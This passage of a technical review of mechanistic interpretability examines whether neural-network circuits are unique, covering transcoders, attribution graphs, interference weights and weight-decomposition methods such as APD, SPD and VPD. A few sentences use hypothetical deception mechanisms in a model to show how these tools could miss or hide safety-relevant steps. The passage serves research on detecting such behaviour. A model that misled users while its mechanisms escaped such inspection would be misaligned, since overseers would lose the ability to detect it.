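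The network with 50 hidden neurons and 100 features described earlier would be a good starting point. Each feature there uses five to seven neurons, which gives at most 128 subsets to test per feature. Suppose a feature uses five neurons equally, and a circuit passes if it loses at most a quarter of the output. The full group and each of the five sets of four neurons then pass, giving six circuits. Any two of them share at least three neurons, so superposition of this kind would produce several circuits but not separate ones. With a tolerance below a fifth, only the full group would pass.

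If superposition is the main reason a function has several circuits, adding features should increase the number of circuits per function once features outnumber neurons. If spare capacity is the main reason, adding features should reduce that number, because the new features use up neurons that could have served as copies. Both effects might occur at once, so the experiment also needs control networks that have the same number of neurons per function but no superposition.

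Making features rarer is another way to increase superposition, but Elhage and colleagues point out that this changes the task, so the losses of networks with different amounts of superposition are not comparable. A tolerance based on loss could therefore be stricter for some networks than for others. It would be safer to test every circuit on the same fixed inputs.

Nobody seems to have published this experiment, though suitable networks exist. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) trained a small network with ten inputs and ten outputs to compute fixed linear combinations of its inputs, so that its circuits would have to share weights. The paper used this network to test a method for separating the circuits and did not count how many would pass as explanations.

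The closest published test is the study of Boolean networks, which varied layer width instead of the number of features. It found that wider layers have more equivalent circuits. Wider layers also have less need for superposition, so this finding favours spare capacity as the main cause. Orthogonalisation pushes directions towards right angles and should reduce overlap, but it was only weakly linked to uniqueness, which also favours spare capacity. However, the study did not measure superposition directly, and its networks were tiny.

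## Circuits built from learned features

Researchers who doubt that neurons are the right parts for a circuit can use the latents of a learned dictionary instead. A latent usually has a clearer meaning than a neuron, and few latents are active at once, so the circuit should be smaller and easier to read. But dictionaries trained on the same activations often contain different latents, and any faults in a dictionary carry over to circuits built from it.

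### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from learned features in Pythia-70M, a small language model. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on its attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream at every layer. They kept whatever each SAE failed to reconstruct, x − x̂, in the circuit as an error node, so the nodes still add up to the model's real activations. These error nodes have no interpretation, and the errors made up 1% to 15% of the variance.

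The task was to match a verb to its subject, as in "The teacher is" and "The teachers are". To find a node's effect, one can run the model on "The teacher", swap in the node's value from "The teachers", and record the change in

m = log P(are) − log P(is).

Because there are too many nodes to test one at a time, Marks and colleagues estimated each effect from the slope of *m*:

effect ≈ (∂m/∂a)(a_patch − a_clean).

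If the swap raises a latent's strength from 0 to 3, and *m* rises by 0.2 per unit, the estimated effect is 0.6. The estimate uses the slope at ten points between the two values, since the slope may change along the way. The circuit includes the nodes with large estimated effects, and its edges are chosen in a similar way.

Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that the circuit recovers, from 0 when every node is set to its average value to 1 for the full model. Feature circuits of fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 neurons to recover half. The comparison favors the feature circuits, because an error node holds a whole vector and a neuron holds one number. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this, and when they removed the residual stream's error nodes, performance collapsed. They also scored circuits only from layer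 2 onwards, since latents in earlier layers tend to respond to particular words that may not appear in the test sentences.

The circuit that Marks and colleagues interpreted is less impressive. It handles sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". Some of its latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs, and others help carry this information past the end of the clause. But to keep the circuit small enough to label by hand, they set a high threshold, and the resulting 86 nodes had a faithfulness of only 0.21, which leaves a lot of room for other mechanisms.

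A partial circuit can still be useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. They switched off the latents that a person judged irrelevant to the task. Accuracy on balanced data rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, compared with 75.5% when they edited neurons. This repair only requires finding latents that carry most of the unwanted information, and other latents might have worked equally well.

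### Transcoders

An MLP's neurons sit between the SAE latents before it and those after it. How much an earlier latent affects a later one depends on which neurons are active, which in turn depends on the input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a latent for Polish surnames that activates some later latent. An experiment on one sentence can show that this happens, but not whether it always happens or whether English surnames would have the same effect.

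A transcoder avoids the problem by replacing the MLP altogether. It has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it reads the MLP's input x and learns to predict the MLP's output. If TC(x) is its prediction and z₁, z₂, … are the strengths of its latents, then

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

Take a latent *i* in one layer, with decoder direction dᵢ, and a latent *j* in a later layer, with encoder direction uⱼ. The connection between them follows in three steps:

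1. When latent *i* has strength zᵢ, its transcoder adds the vector zᵢdᵢ to the residual stream.
2. Later components only add to the residual stream, so zᵢdᵢ is still part of the sum that reaches latent *j*.
3. Before its ReLU, latent *j* takes the dot product of uⱼ with that sum. The dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so latent *i* contributes uⱼ·(zᵢdᵢ) = zᵢ(dᵢ·uⱼ).

The factor zᵢ depends on the input, while dᵢ·uⱼ, called a virtual weight, is fixed once training ends. If the virtual weight is 0.5 and zᵢ is 4, latent *i* adds 2 to latent *j*'s input. This calculation covers the direct path within one token's position. When an attention head carries the signal from another token, the contribution also depends on how strongly the head attends to that token.

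Researchers can use the fixed weights to interpret a latent without looking at any text. For one latent in GPT-2 small, the tokens with the strongest direct connections included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which suggests that the latent responds to Polish surnames. Transcoder latents seem about as easy to interpret as SAE latents. In a blind comparison, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents.

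### Attribution graphs

Language models often strengthen the same feature over several layers, and separate transcoders then learn a near-copy of it in each layer. To avoid this, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of the MLP in layer ℓ is therefore a sum over all layers up to ℓ:

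ŷ_ℓ = Σₖ W_dec^(k→ℓ) a_k, for k = 1 to ℓ,

where a_k holds the strengths of the latents in layer *k*. The researchers, at Anthropic, trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

When the largest cross-layer transcoder replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version, the local replacement model, for each prompt they study. They add the difference between each MLP's real output and its reconstruction as error nodes, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values for that prompt. This model gives exactly the original output, though *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) stresses that the match holds only for the given input, because the error terms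 are specific to it.

With those values frozen, each latent's input is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. An attribution graph shows these contributions. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error nodes and the possible outputs, and each edge is the source's activation multiplied by a weight. A full graph can have millions of edges, so researchers prune it to the nodes and edges that most influence the output.

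Because attention is frozen, a graph can show what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a latent for tokens that follow "(b)", but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. In July 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team published a method on its Transformer Circuits Thread for adding explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

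Error nodes leave another gap, because they have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. Ameisen and colleagues measure the gap with two scores. The completeness score is roughly the share of the important nodes' inputs that do not come from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that researchers can trace all the way back to the prompt's tokens. For one prompt, they give these scores for transcoders with 10 million latents each:

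| Type of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, so the cross-layer transcoder's higher replacement score probably comes mostly from its shorter paths rather than from explaining each step better. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer transcoders. If every step loses the same share of influence to error nodes, the predicted replacement scores are 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, close to those in the table.

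### How Claude adds 36 and 59

One published graph traces how Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". Some latents respond to the last digit of each number and others to its approximate size, and these feed separate paths. On one path, a latent that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 promotes answers ending in 5. On another, latents promote answers near 92. Together, the two paths favour 95.

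Ameisen and colleagues tested this account by setting groups of latents to the negative of their normal activation. When they did this to the latents for the final 6, Haiku answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit changed to 8, as in 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for the final 9 should have produced 92, from 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. The graph correctly predicts which part of the answer will change, but not always what it will change to.

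The intermediate latents, such as the one for "6 and 9", exist partly because of how transcoders and MLPs work. Before the threshold is applied, a latent's input is the sum of one amount that depends on the first number and another that depends on the second. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore have the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A latent that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so no latent can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step.

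Other research suggests that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometry. In a 2025 review by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others, developers of attribution graphs acknowledge that the graphs do not recover this structure. They write that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures because training rewards preserving information but not geometry. They also describe the graphs as "execution traces", which can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

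### Superposition between the weights

Superposition makes the fixed virtual weights hard to interpret, even if the dictionary contains exactly the right features, so they don't readily provide the general account that a single graph lacks.

Suppose a layer with two neurons represents three features along the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The next layer is meant to copy them with weights of 1, 1 and 0.3, and it reads each feature along that feature's own direction. The actual weights between the features and their copies are as follows:

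| | From feature 1 | From feature 2 | From feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To copy of feature 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| To copy of feature 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| To copy of feature 3 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.3 |

Only the weights of 1, 1 and 0.3 belong to the intended circuit. The others exist because the directions overlap, and Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call them interference weights. If Aᵢⱼ is the intended weight from feature *j* to output *i*, and the directions wⱼ have length 1, the actual weight in this example is

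Uᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ + Σₖ Aᵢₖ(wₖ·wⱼ), for all k other than j.

The first term is the real connection, and the sum is interference from the other features. A size threshold can't separate the two here, because any threshold low enough to keep the real weight of 0.3 also keeps the two interference weights of 0.71.

Olah and colleagues found the same overlap in size when they trained a toy network to represent 128 features in 16 dimensions. They also trained two copies of a simpler network, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, from different random seeds. After full training, the real weights agreed perfectly but the interference weights did not, so the copies shared one circuit with different accidental connections around it. Comparing seeds could therefore help identify real weights. In a language model, however, researchers would first have to match features between seeds, and learned latents often have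 no counterpart under another seed.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, showed that a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters has interference weights too. To complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" is to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data, so that weight can only make the model's predictions worse. The weight connects an input token to an output token without passing through any learned latent, so a bad dictionary cannot have caused it.

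With a transcoder in place of the MLP, the model had about 331 million virtual weights. Turner and colleagues estimated how much each one affects the output and, for a sample, measured whether removing the weight raised or lowered the loss. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Removing the 70% with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01 nats but left about 100 million weights. Nearly half of the sampled weights were helpful on average, so filtering out interference cannot by itself give a small circuit. Turner and colleagues conclude that researchers need a better set of units, in which the same model might look much sparser.

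Attribution graphs partly avoid the problem, which Olah and colleagues say was a major reason for designing them. A graph leaves out inactive latents, so a large weight between two latents that are never active together does not appear, but interference between two active latents still does. Ameisen and colleagues also tried weighting connections by how often both latents are active, which removed many puzzling connections. But this weighting hides inhibition, because a latent that reliably suppresses another is rarely active at the same time. For example, it could hide a latent that reliably suppresses warnings about deception.

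### The network and its replacement

Even with no interference, an attribution graph describes a replacement for the network, and the replacement could reach the same outputs in a different way. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), the network computes the absolute value of each input separately. In 5% of the training data, the first three inputs were 1 and the rest were 0. A transcoder trained on this data learned a latent specifically for that pattern, although the network has no such part. Sparsity favours this solution because memorising the pattern takes one active latent, while handling the inputs separately takes three.

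Olah reduced the problem by also training the transcoder to match how the network's output responds to small changes in its input. This removed the special latent, but Olah doubts that a perfect match is desirable in real models, because superposition also affects those responses.

Cross-layer transcoders can also hide intermediate steps in a computation. Suppose a network computes feature B from feature A in one layer, and feature C from B in the next. One latent that detects A could write both B and C. Ameisen and colleagues' sparsity penalty depends on the combined length of everything a latent writes. If B and C each have length 1, one latent that writes both has a combined length of √2, or about 1.41, whereas two separate latents have a total length of 2. The penalty therefore favours the single latent wherever it fits the training data. The graph then shows A leading directly to C,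 although disabling B in the real network would prevent C. If B were a decision to mislead the user, the graph would omit the most important step for safety.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that this happens in a small network built to compute a Boolean function in several steps. It also gives preliminary evidence from language models, where cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes implied sharply different accounts of the same behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues had already noted the risk. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", their per-layer graph contained latents for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforced one another over several layers. The cross-layer graph did not show this reinforcement. If the model really does work through these repeated steps, the cross-layer graph's shorter path raises the replacement score but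 is less faithful to the model.

To check their graphs, Ameisen and colleagues changed latents in both the real model and its local replacement. One layer later, the effects in the two pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over later layers. Influence in the graph also predicted how strongly removing one latent would affect another, with a rank correlation of 0.72. Their case studies used a more lenient test, in which they usually changed whole groups of latents at once and picked the range of layers where the change had the largest effect.

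A replacement model can imitate the original model's output more closely without giving better graphs. Lindsey and colleagues' review reports an attempt to bring a replacement model's predictions closer to GPT-2's by fine-tuning its transcoders. The divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the graphs' replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

### Whether the graphs are stable

The most direct test of whether a different dictionary gives a different attribution graph would be to retrain a transcoder from a new random seed and compare the graphs. Nobody seems to have done this, and the published measurements vary other factors.

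Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them. They found none, and latents were more specialised in transcoders that had more of them. They therefore grouped related latents by hand, but the groups depend on who makes them.

The circuit also depends on how much the graph is pruned. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) computed one attribution graph per prompt and pruned it with nine combinations of thresholds. Two pruned versions of the same graph had an average IoU of 0.33 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.35 for Llama 3.2 1B. Parekh chose the combinations to differ, loosening the node threshold while tightening the edge threshold, so these figures probably overstate how much ordinary analyses disagree.

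About 1 in 40 of the edges that survived at least one of the nine prunings survived all nine, but these edges carried 81% of the total edge weight in Gemma and 89% in Llama. In a test on 20 prompts, Parekh replaced the activations of the nodes in this core with activations from a prompt that had a different answer. This moved the output 57% as far towards the other answer as replacing every node that survived any pruning. Replacing random nodes moved it 20% as far. The core therefore affects the model's output, but all nine versions came from the same transcoder, so a different transcoder might produce a different core.

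Circuits can also change with the example prompts used to find them. *CircuitSteer* (2026) built circuits of SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B from two samples of example data. The circuits had an edge IoU of 0.77 on one task and 0.58 on a sycophancy task, but the steering directions the paper derived from them were nearly identical. This is expected, because the paper averages over the latents in a circuit and ignores how they are connected. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that the edges are right.

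*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) compared graphs from 100 prompts for each of several concepts. The graphs varied at the periphery, but the latents that best predicted the concept appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random latent. The paper calls this a "canonical mechanistic core". However, a random latent is an easy baseline to beat, since most latents are inactive on any given prompt. Every graph also drew on the same dictionary again.

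## Splitting the weights into components

While transcoders replace parts of a network, parameter decomposition splits the network's own weights into components that add up to the original weights. The aim is a split in which each input needs only a few components. This is appealing because the weights do the computing, and activations are only the results. The components also run in the original architecture, so they can't use any operation that the network lacks.

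### Three requirements for a component

All of a network's weights, written as one long list, form a vector in parameter space. A component is another vector of the same length, so it can include weights from several neurons, attention heads and layers. *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, which introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), gives the example of a network that stores, across several layers, the fact that the sky is blue. If one vector holds this fact, subtracting that vector from the weights should change the output only on inputs where the network uses the fact.

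There are endless ways to write a list of numbers as a sum, so APD adds requirements. Let θ be the original weights, P₁, P₂, … the components, and f(x; θ) the network's output on input *x*. APD has three requirements:

- Faithfulness means that the components sum to θ. The loss is the mean squared difference between θ and P₁ + P₂ + … .
- Minimality means that each input needs few components. APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, adds up the *k* highest-scoring ones to get κ(x), and penalises the difference between f(x; θ) and f(x; κ(x)).
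- Simplicity means that each component uses as little machinery as possible. APD measures this by rank. A rank-one matrix reads one direction and writes one direction, and a matrix of rank *r* needs *r* such pairs. Rank changes in jumps, so APD penalises a smooth substitute, Σ|λ|ᵖ, where the λ are the singular values of the active components' matrices and *p* is between 0 and 1.

Training minimises a weighted sum of the three losses:

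L = L_faithfulness + αL_minimality + βL_simplicity.

Without the simplicity term, a decomposition could treat the whole network as a single component and be perfectly faithful while using only one component per input.

### Five features in two dimensions

The first test used Elhage and colleagues' toy model, x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), with five features and two hidden neurons. W has two rows, one for each neuron, and five columns, each giving one feature's direction. The two obvious ways to split W are into two matrices that each keep one row, or into five that each keep one column. In both cases, the matrices sum exactly to W and each has rank one.

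Minimality favors whichever split uses fewer components on each input. When only one feature is active, the split by features needs one component, while the split by neurons generally needs both. Removing the other four columns barely changes the output, because the ReLU was already suppressing most of their interference. If three or more features were usually active at once, the split by neurons would need fewer components. Parameter decomposition therefore relies on sparsity, just as dictionary learning does.

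APD found the five columns. Their directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 to the true ones, and the average was 0.996 in a larger model with 40 features in ten dimensions. The components' columns were too short, by about 11% in the small model and 6.5% in the larger one. APD also needed extensive tuning, and the five-feature case worked only after the researchers changed how they calculated the attributions. Standard methods such as singular value decomposition could not have found the five columns, because they give no more components than the rank of the matrix, which is two in the five-feature model.

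Five directions in a plane are overcomplete. But W contains ten weights, so the five components are vectors in a ten-dimensional space, where they are not overcomplete. So superposition in the activations doesn't require an overcomplete description of the weights. This doesn't make the description unique, because splitting W by neurons also gives components that are not overcomplete.

APD also found a component for each of the 100 functions in the compressed-computation network with 50 neurons, though some components partly handled a second function. This result is harder to interpret because Bhagat and colleagues later traced much of the network's low loss to a side effect of its embedding.

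### Rank-one pieces and random masks

Each APD component takes as much memory as the whole network, researchers have to choose *k* in advance, and gradients can give a wrong estimate of what a component does. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addresses all three problems with a method called SPD. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, uvᵀ, where v is the direction the subcomponent reads and u is the direction it writes. For a matrix of 768 by 3,072 weights, storing a subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers instead of about 2.4 million. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

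SPD also trains small auxiliary networks to predict each subcomponent's causal importance, *g*, on each input. An importance of 1 means that the network needs the subcomponent, and 0 means that removing it should make no difference. During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with *g* = 1 always stays in full. One with *g* = 0 can be kept, removed or scaled down to any strength in between. The loss is

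L = L_faithfulness + β₁L_masked + β₂L_layerwise + β₃Σ|g|ᵖ.

The second term penalises changes in the output when every layer has random masks. The third does the same with masks in one layer at a time, which gives a less noisy signal. The last term pushes the importances towards zero.

Random masks are used because removing everything that seems unimportant at once can miss subcomponents whose effects cancel out. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes them together would make both seem unimportant. Removing only one changes the output by 5, so random masks can reveal that the network is using them.

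SPD recovered the expected mechanisms in all of APD's toy models without the shrinkage, and it also recovered them in two harder models. But a subcomponent lies within one matrix and has rank one, so a larger mechanism appears as several subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues knew which subcomponents belonged together in the toy models. They did not provide a way to group them in networks whose mechanisms are unknown, which they left to later work.

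The grouping matters for uniqueness because the operation a group performs can be unique even when its subcomponents are not. Suppose a layer copies a plane of activations unchanged. Two subcomponents can do this by copying along the axes (1, 0) and (0, 1), or along the diagonals (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both pairs sum to the same matrix, and if the inputs fill the plane, neither pair is sparser.

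### Removal in any combination

Random masks can miss rare combinations that change the output a lot. Suppose 100 subcomponents are unimportant on some input, and 50 of them add 0.1 to an output while the other 50 subtract 0.1. Under random masks, their total typically stays within about 0.3 of zero. But if we keep only the 50 that add, the total is 5.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore trained with the worst masks they could find as well as random ones. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), uses gradients to search for values of *r* that change the output as much as possible, then adjusts the subcomponents to reduce that change. Ideally, researchers could fully or partly remove any combination of the unimportant subcomponents without changing the output.

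This demand rules out invented components, which the requirement of an exact sum cannot do. For every training input, one could invent a component that gives the right output on that input alone. One leftover component, never marked as important, can always make the sum equal the original weights. This decomposition would be faithful and would need just one component per input, but it would be a lookup table with no connection to how the network works. It fails under VPD because restoring some of the "unimportant" components would ruin the output.

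VPD also leaves a remainder, Δ, which is the difference between each original matrix and the sum of its subcomponents. VPD treats Δ as unimportant on every input, so the search can remove it. A separate penalty keeps Δ small.

VPD also discourages subcomponents that do two unrelated jobs. In some decompositions, the researchers noticed subcomponents that seemed to do one job when their activation was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. VPD therefore penalizes a subcomponent more if it is important often. If a subcomponent has an importance of 1 on *n* tokens in a batch and 0 elsewhere, its penalty is proportional to n log₂(1 + n). One subcomponent that is important on 512 tokens has a penalty of about 4,609 units, while two that are important on 256 tokens each have a total penalty of about 4,099.

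Requiring that parts be removable in any combination can be too strict. If a network packs many circuits into shared neurons, each inactive circuit adds a little noise, which normally cancels out. As with the 100 subcomponents above, a search could remove only the parts whose noise has one sign, so that the remaining noise no longer cancels and a good decomposition fails the test. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the search use the same values of *r* for every input in a batch, so that it has to find flaws that affect many inputs. They say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

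### A language model in 38,912 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a large text dataset. They split its 24 non-embedding weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these had an average importance above one millionth, and processing a typical token required 205.

Many subcomponents had clear roles, and in attention layers they usually spanned several heads. One pair in the second layer made several heads attend to recent tokens. When the researchers removed the pair's query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply, while removing other query subcomponents had little effect. A circuit diagram with one node per attention head would split this single mechanism into several pieces.

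They then varied the number of available subcomponents from about 19,500 to 156,000, or half to four times the original number. In every case, 6,500 to 7,000 were live, here meaning active at least once per million tokens. In the transcoders they trained for comparison, by contrast, almost every latent was live whether the dictionary had about 4,000 latents or 32,000, so the number of units depended on the dictionary size the researchers chose.

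A stable count is good evidence that VPD does not keep splitting units just because it has spare capacity. A second comparison by Bushnaq and colleagues is harder to interpret. They measured the share of units in a small decomposition that had more than one match (a cosine similarity above 0.5) in a large one, and found 57% for transcoders and 2.7% for VPD. But VPD's subcomponents generally match poorly between runs, and a subcomponent with no match counts as unsplit.

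VPD was also less sensitive than transcoders to how the MLPs were replaced. Some transcoders learned to imitate all the MLPs while each received its input from the original model. With those inputs, they raised the model's loss by 0.18 at best, but the increase was around 3 when each transcoder's input already contained the others' errors. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 under both conditions. The transcoders had fitted one particular way of replacing the MLPs as well as what each MLP computes.

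Keeping only the subcomponents marked as important raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level that the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute. The adversarial test went much worse. The table shows how far the output distribution moved from the original, measured by KL divergence, as the search for harmful masks ran for longer:

| Search steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
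| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 320 steps, removing parts that VPD had marked as unimportant therefore left the model much worse than one that guesses at random. Noise in single inputs is unlikely to explain this, since the search had to use the same values of *r* across 128 passages of text. Bushnaq and colleagues expect better training to improve robustness greatly. Until it does, a VPD circuit could leave out parts that affect the output.

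Researchers disagree about whether the method is ready for larger models. The post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* called parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which proposes a rival method that ties weight components to activations, reports that VPD's decompositions of larger models are uninterpretable and work poorly for editing.

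### Stable counts and unstable components

Different runs of VPD could each find about 7,000 live subcomponents but not the same ones. In the example of the copied plane, every run finds two subcomponents, but one run might find the axes and another the diagonals.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by decomposing the same network with different random seeds. For each unit, they took the highest cosine similarity with any unit in the other run, then averaged these values.

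| Units compared | Average highest similarity between seeds |
|---|---|
| VPD write directions (u) | 0.48 |
| VPD read directions (v) | 0.52 |
| Whole VPD subcomponents (uvᵀ) | 0.28 |
| VPD subcomponents grouped into components | 0.32 |
| Transcoder latents, trained on the model's final output | 0.44 |
| Transcoder latents, trained layer by layer | 0.81 |

Untrained subcomponents scored about 0.13 for single directions and 0.01 for whole subcomponents. The runs therefore agree far more than chance would predict, but they do not produce the same set of subcomponents.

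The training objective seems to explain much of the gap between VPD and the best transcoders. The transcoders' score fell from 0.81 to 0.44 when they were trained to match only the model's final output, as VPD is. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders trained only on the output also gave different latents across seeds. Many internal changes leave the output the same, so matching the output constrains the units less than matching every layer's activations. But the higher score does not show that ordinary transcoders are closer to the network's own mechanisms, because two dictionaries can contain the same mistake.

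VPD runs may disagree partly because they split the same larger mechanism along different directions. For the copied plane, the axes and diagonals have a similarity of 0.71 as directions and 0.5 as whole subcomponents, but their sums are identical. If this were the main cause, grouping subcomponents into components should have brought the runs much closer together, but it raised their similarity only from 0.28 to 0.32. However, the grouping was rough. The researchers did not tune it carefully, and it can miss a mechanism that works across several tokens because VPD groups subcomponents that tend to be important at the same token.

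Redundancy is another reason to expect several answers. Suppose a model has two mechanisms for deception, each sufficient on its own. If VPD marks the first as important and the second as unimportant, the output is preserved whatever is done to the second, and the reverse assignment works equally well. Marking both as unimportant fails because the search can remove both, while marking both as important incurs a larger penalty. The objective therefore favours reporting one mechanism but does not determine which.

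Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) raise the same concern in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* and say nobody has addressed it for full decompositions. Their method decomposes only what a network uses on chosen inputs and leaves the rest in one large remainder. They applied it to the same 67-million-parameter model, targeting only two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers usually complete with "np" and "pd".

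Here, two random seeds largely agreed. Their read directions were highly similar, and their write directions were slightly less consistent in the parts that compute the attention pattern. Vigouroux and Sharkey also decomposed the model for each prompt separately. Of the 77 subcomponents in the joint decomposition, 69 had a strong match in at least one of the separate ones. But two short prompts produce only a few activation vectors, which may make agreement much easier. Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that these subcomponents are not identical to those from a full decomposition, because they process only the part of activation space that the target inputs reach.

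Components can also be useful without being unique. In a 12-layer model, Vigouroux and Sharkey chose two pairs of subcomponents specific to the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". They swapped the write directions within each pair and adjusted their strengths. The model then completed the numpy prompt with "pd" and the pandas prompt with "np", while its output on most other text barely changed. Training had not optimised for such swaps, so the result is good evidence that these subcomponents capture how the model stores the two completions. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a small case study on the 67-million-parameter model, found that fine-tuning worked better when it changed only one subcomponent specific to German.

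Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that there is one correct decomposition and think there may be "an entire space of optimal parameter components", all faithful to how the network computes. They also argue that faithfulness matters more than agreement between seeds. But the decompositions they compared fail the adversarial test, so the differences between seeds may come from a lack of faithfulness. Better training might make the components more alike, or it might produce several robust decompositions that still differ, and only the second outcome would support the idea of a space of equally good answers.

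### Mechanisms that do not add

APD, SPD and VPD all assume that removing a mechanism means subtracting a fixed set of weights. According to Shi and colleagues, Olah and colleagues question whether mechanisms combine linearly in this way.

The assumption could fail because of normalisation. Suppose mechanism A should add 1 to some output, while mechanism B writes a large vector to the residual stream on the same inputs. The normalisation step then scales everything down, and training compensates by giving A a weight of 1.2. If we subtract B, the scaling disappears and A adds 1.2 instead of 1, so no fixed weight for A is right both with and without B. VPD would have to mark B as important wherever A is important, even if the information B carries is irrelevant there.

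Weights can always be written as a sum, but whether the parts work independently is an empirical question. VPD's adversarial test partly answers it, because removing some parts would damage the output if the others had been adjusted to work with them. The large errors after 320 steps could therefore mean that VPD had not trained well enough or that some of this network's mechanisms do not add, and the results do not show which. The toy models help little, because researchers chose them expecting their mechanisms to add.

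The effects of the components may not add up, even if their weights do. Several subcomponents can feed the same MLP neuron, and the neuron's nonlinear function makes the effect of each depend on the others. Researchers with a complete list of components would therefore still have to work out how they interact. Bushnaq and colleagues roughly estimated these interactions from how often two subcomponents strongly influence the same neurons at the same time. Most pairs in the first layer interacted weakly, but a few subcomponents interacted with nearly all the others. The second layer had many more strong interactions, which the researchers take as a possible sign that VPD decomposed it badly.

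## Other proposed units

Learned dictionaries and weight components both need a second round of training, and different runs give different units. Some researchers have looked for units that come directly from the network, while others have changed what counts as a unit or how the network is trained.

### Neurons

The architecture fixes the neurons of an MLP, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Anyone who examines the same network therefore finds the same neurons, apart from renumbering and rescaling that don't change the network's output. An attention head has no such fixed set of units, because one can rotate its value vectors and undo the rotation in its output weights.

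Researchers gave up on neurons partly because neuron circuits seemed much larger than circuits of SAE latents, as in Marks and colleagues' tests of subject-verb agreement. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that such comparisons should have used the neurons' activations. Earlier work used the coordinates of the MLP's output, after a weight matrix has mixed the neurons together. Switching to the activations before this mixing made the circuits in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller.

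They closed the remaining gap with SAE latents by using a better way to choose the neurons, called RelP. For a pair of inputs such as "The parents" and "The parent", it works like this:

1. Record how much each neuron's activation differs between the two inputs.
2. Freeze the nonlinear parts of the model at their values for the first input. For example, a neuron that computes xσ(x) becomes *x* times a fixed number.
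3. Use the gradient of this simplified model to estimate how much each neuron affects the preference for "are" over "is".
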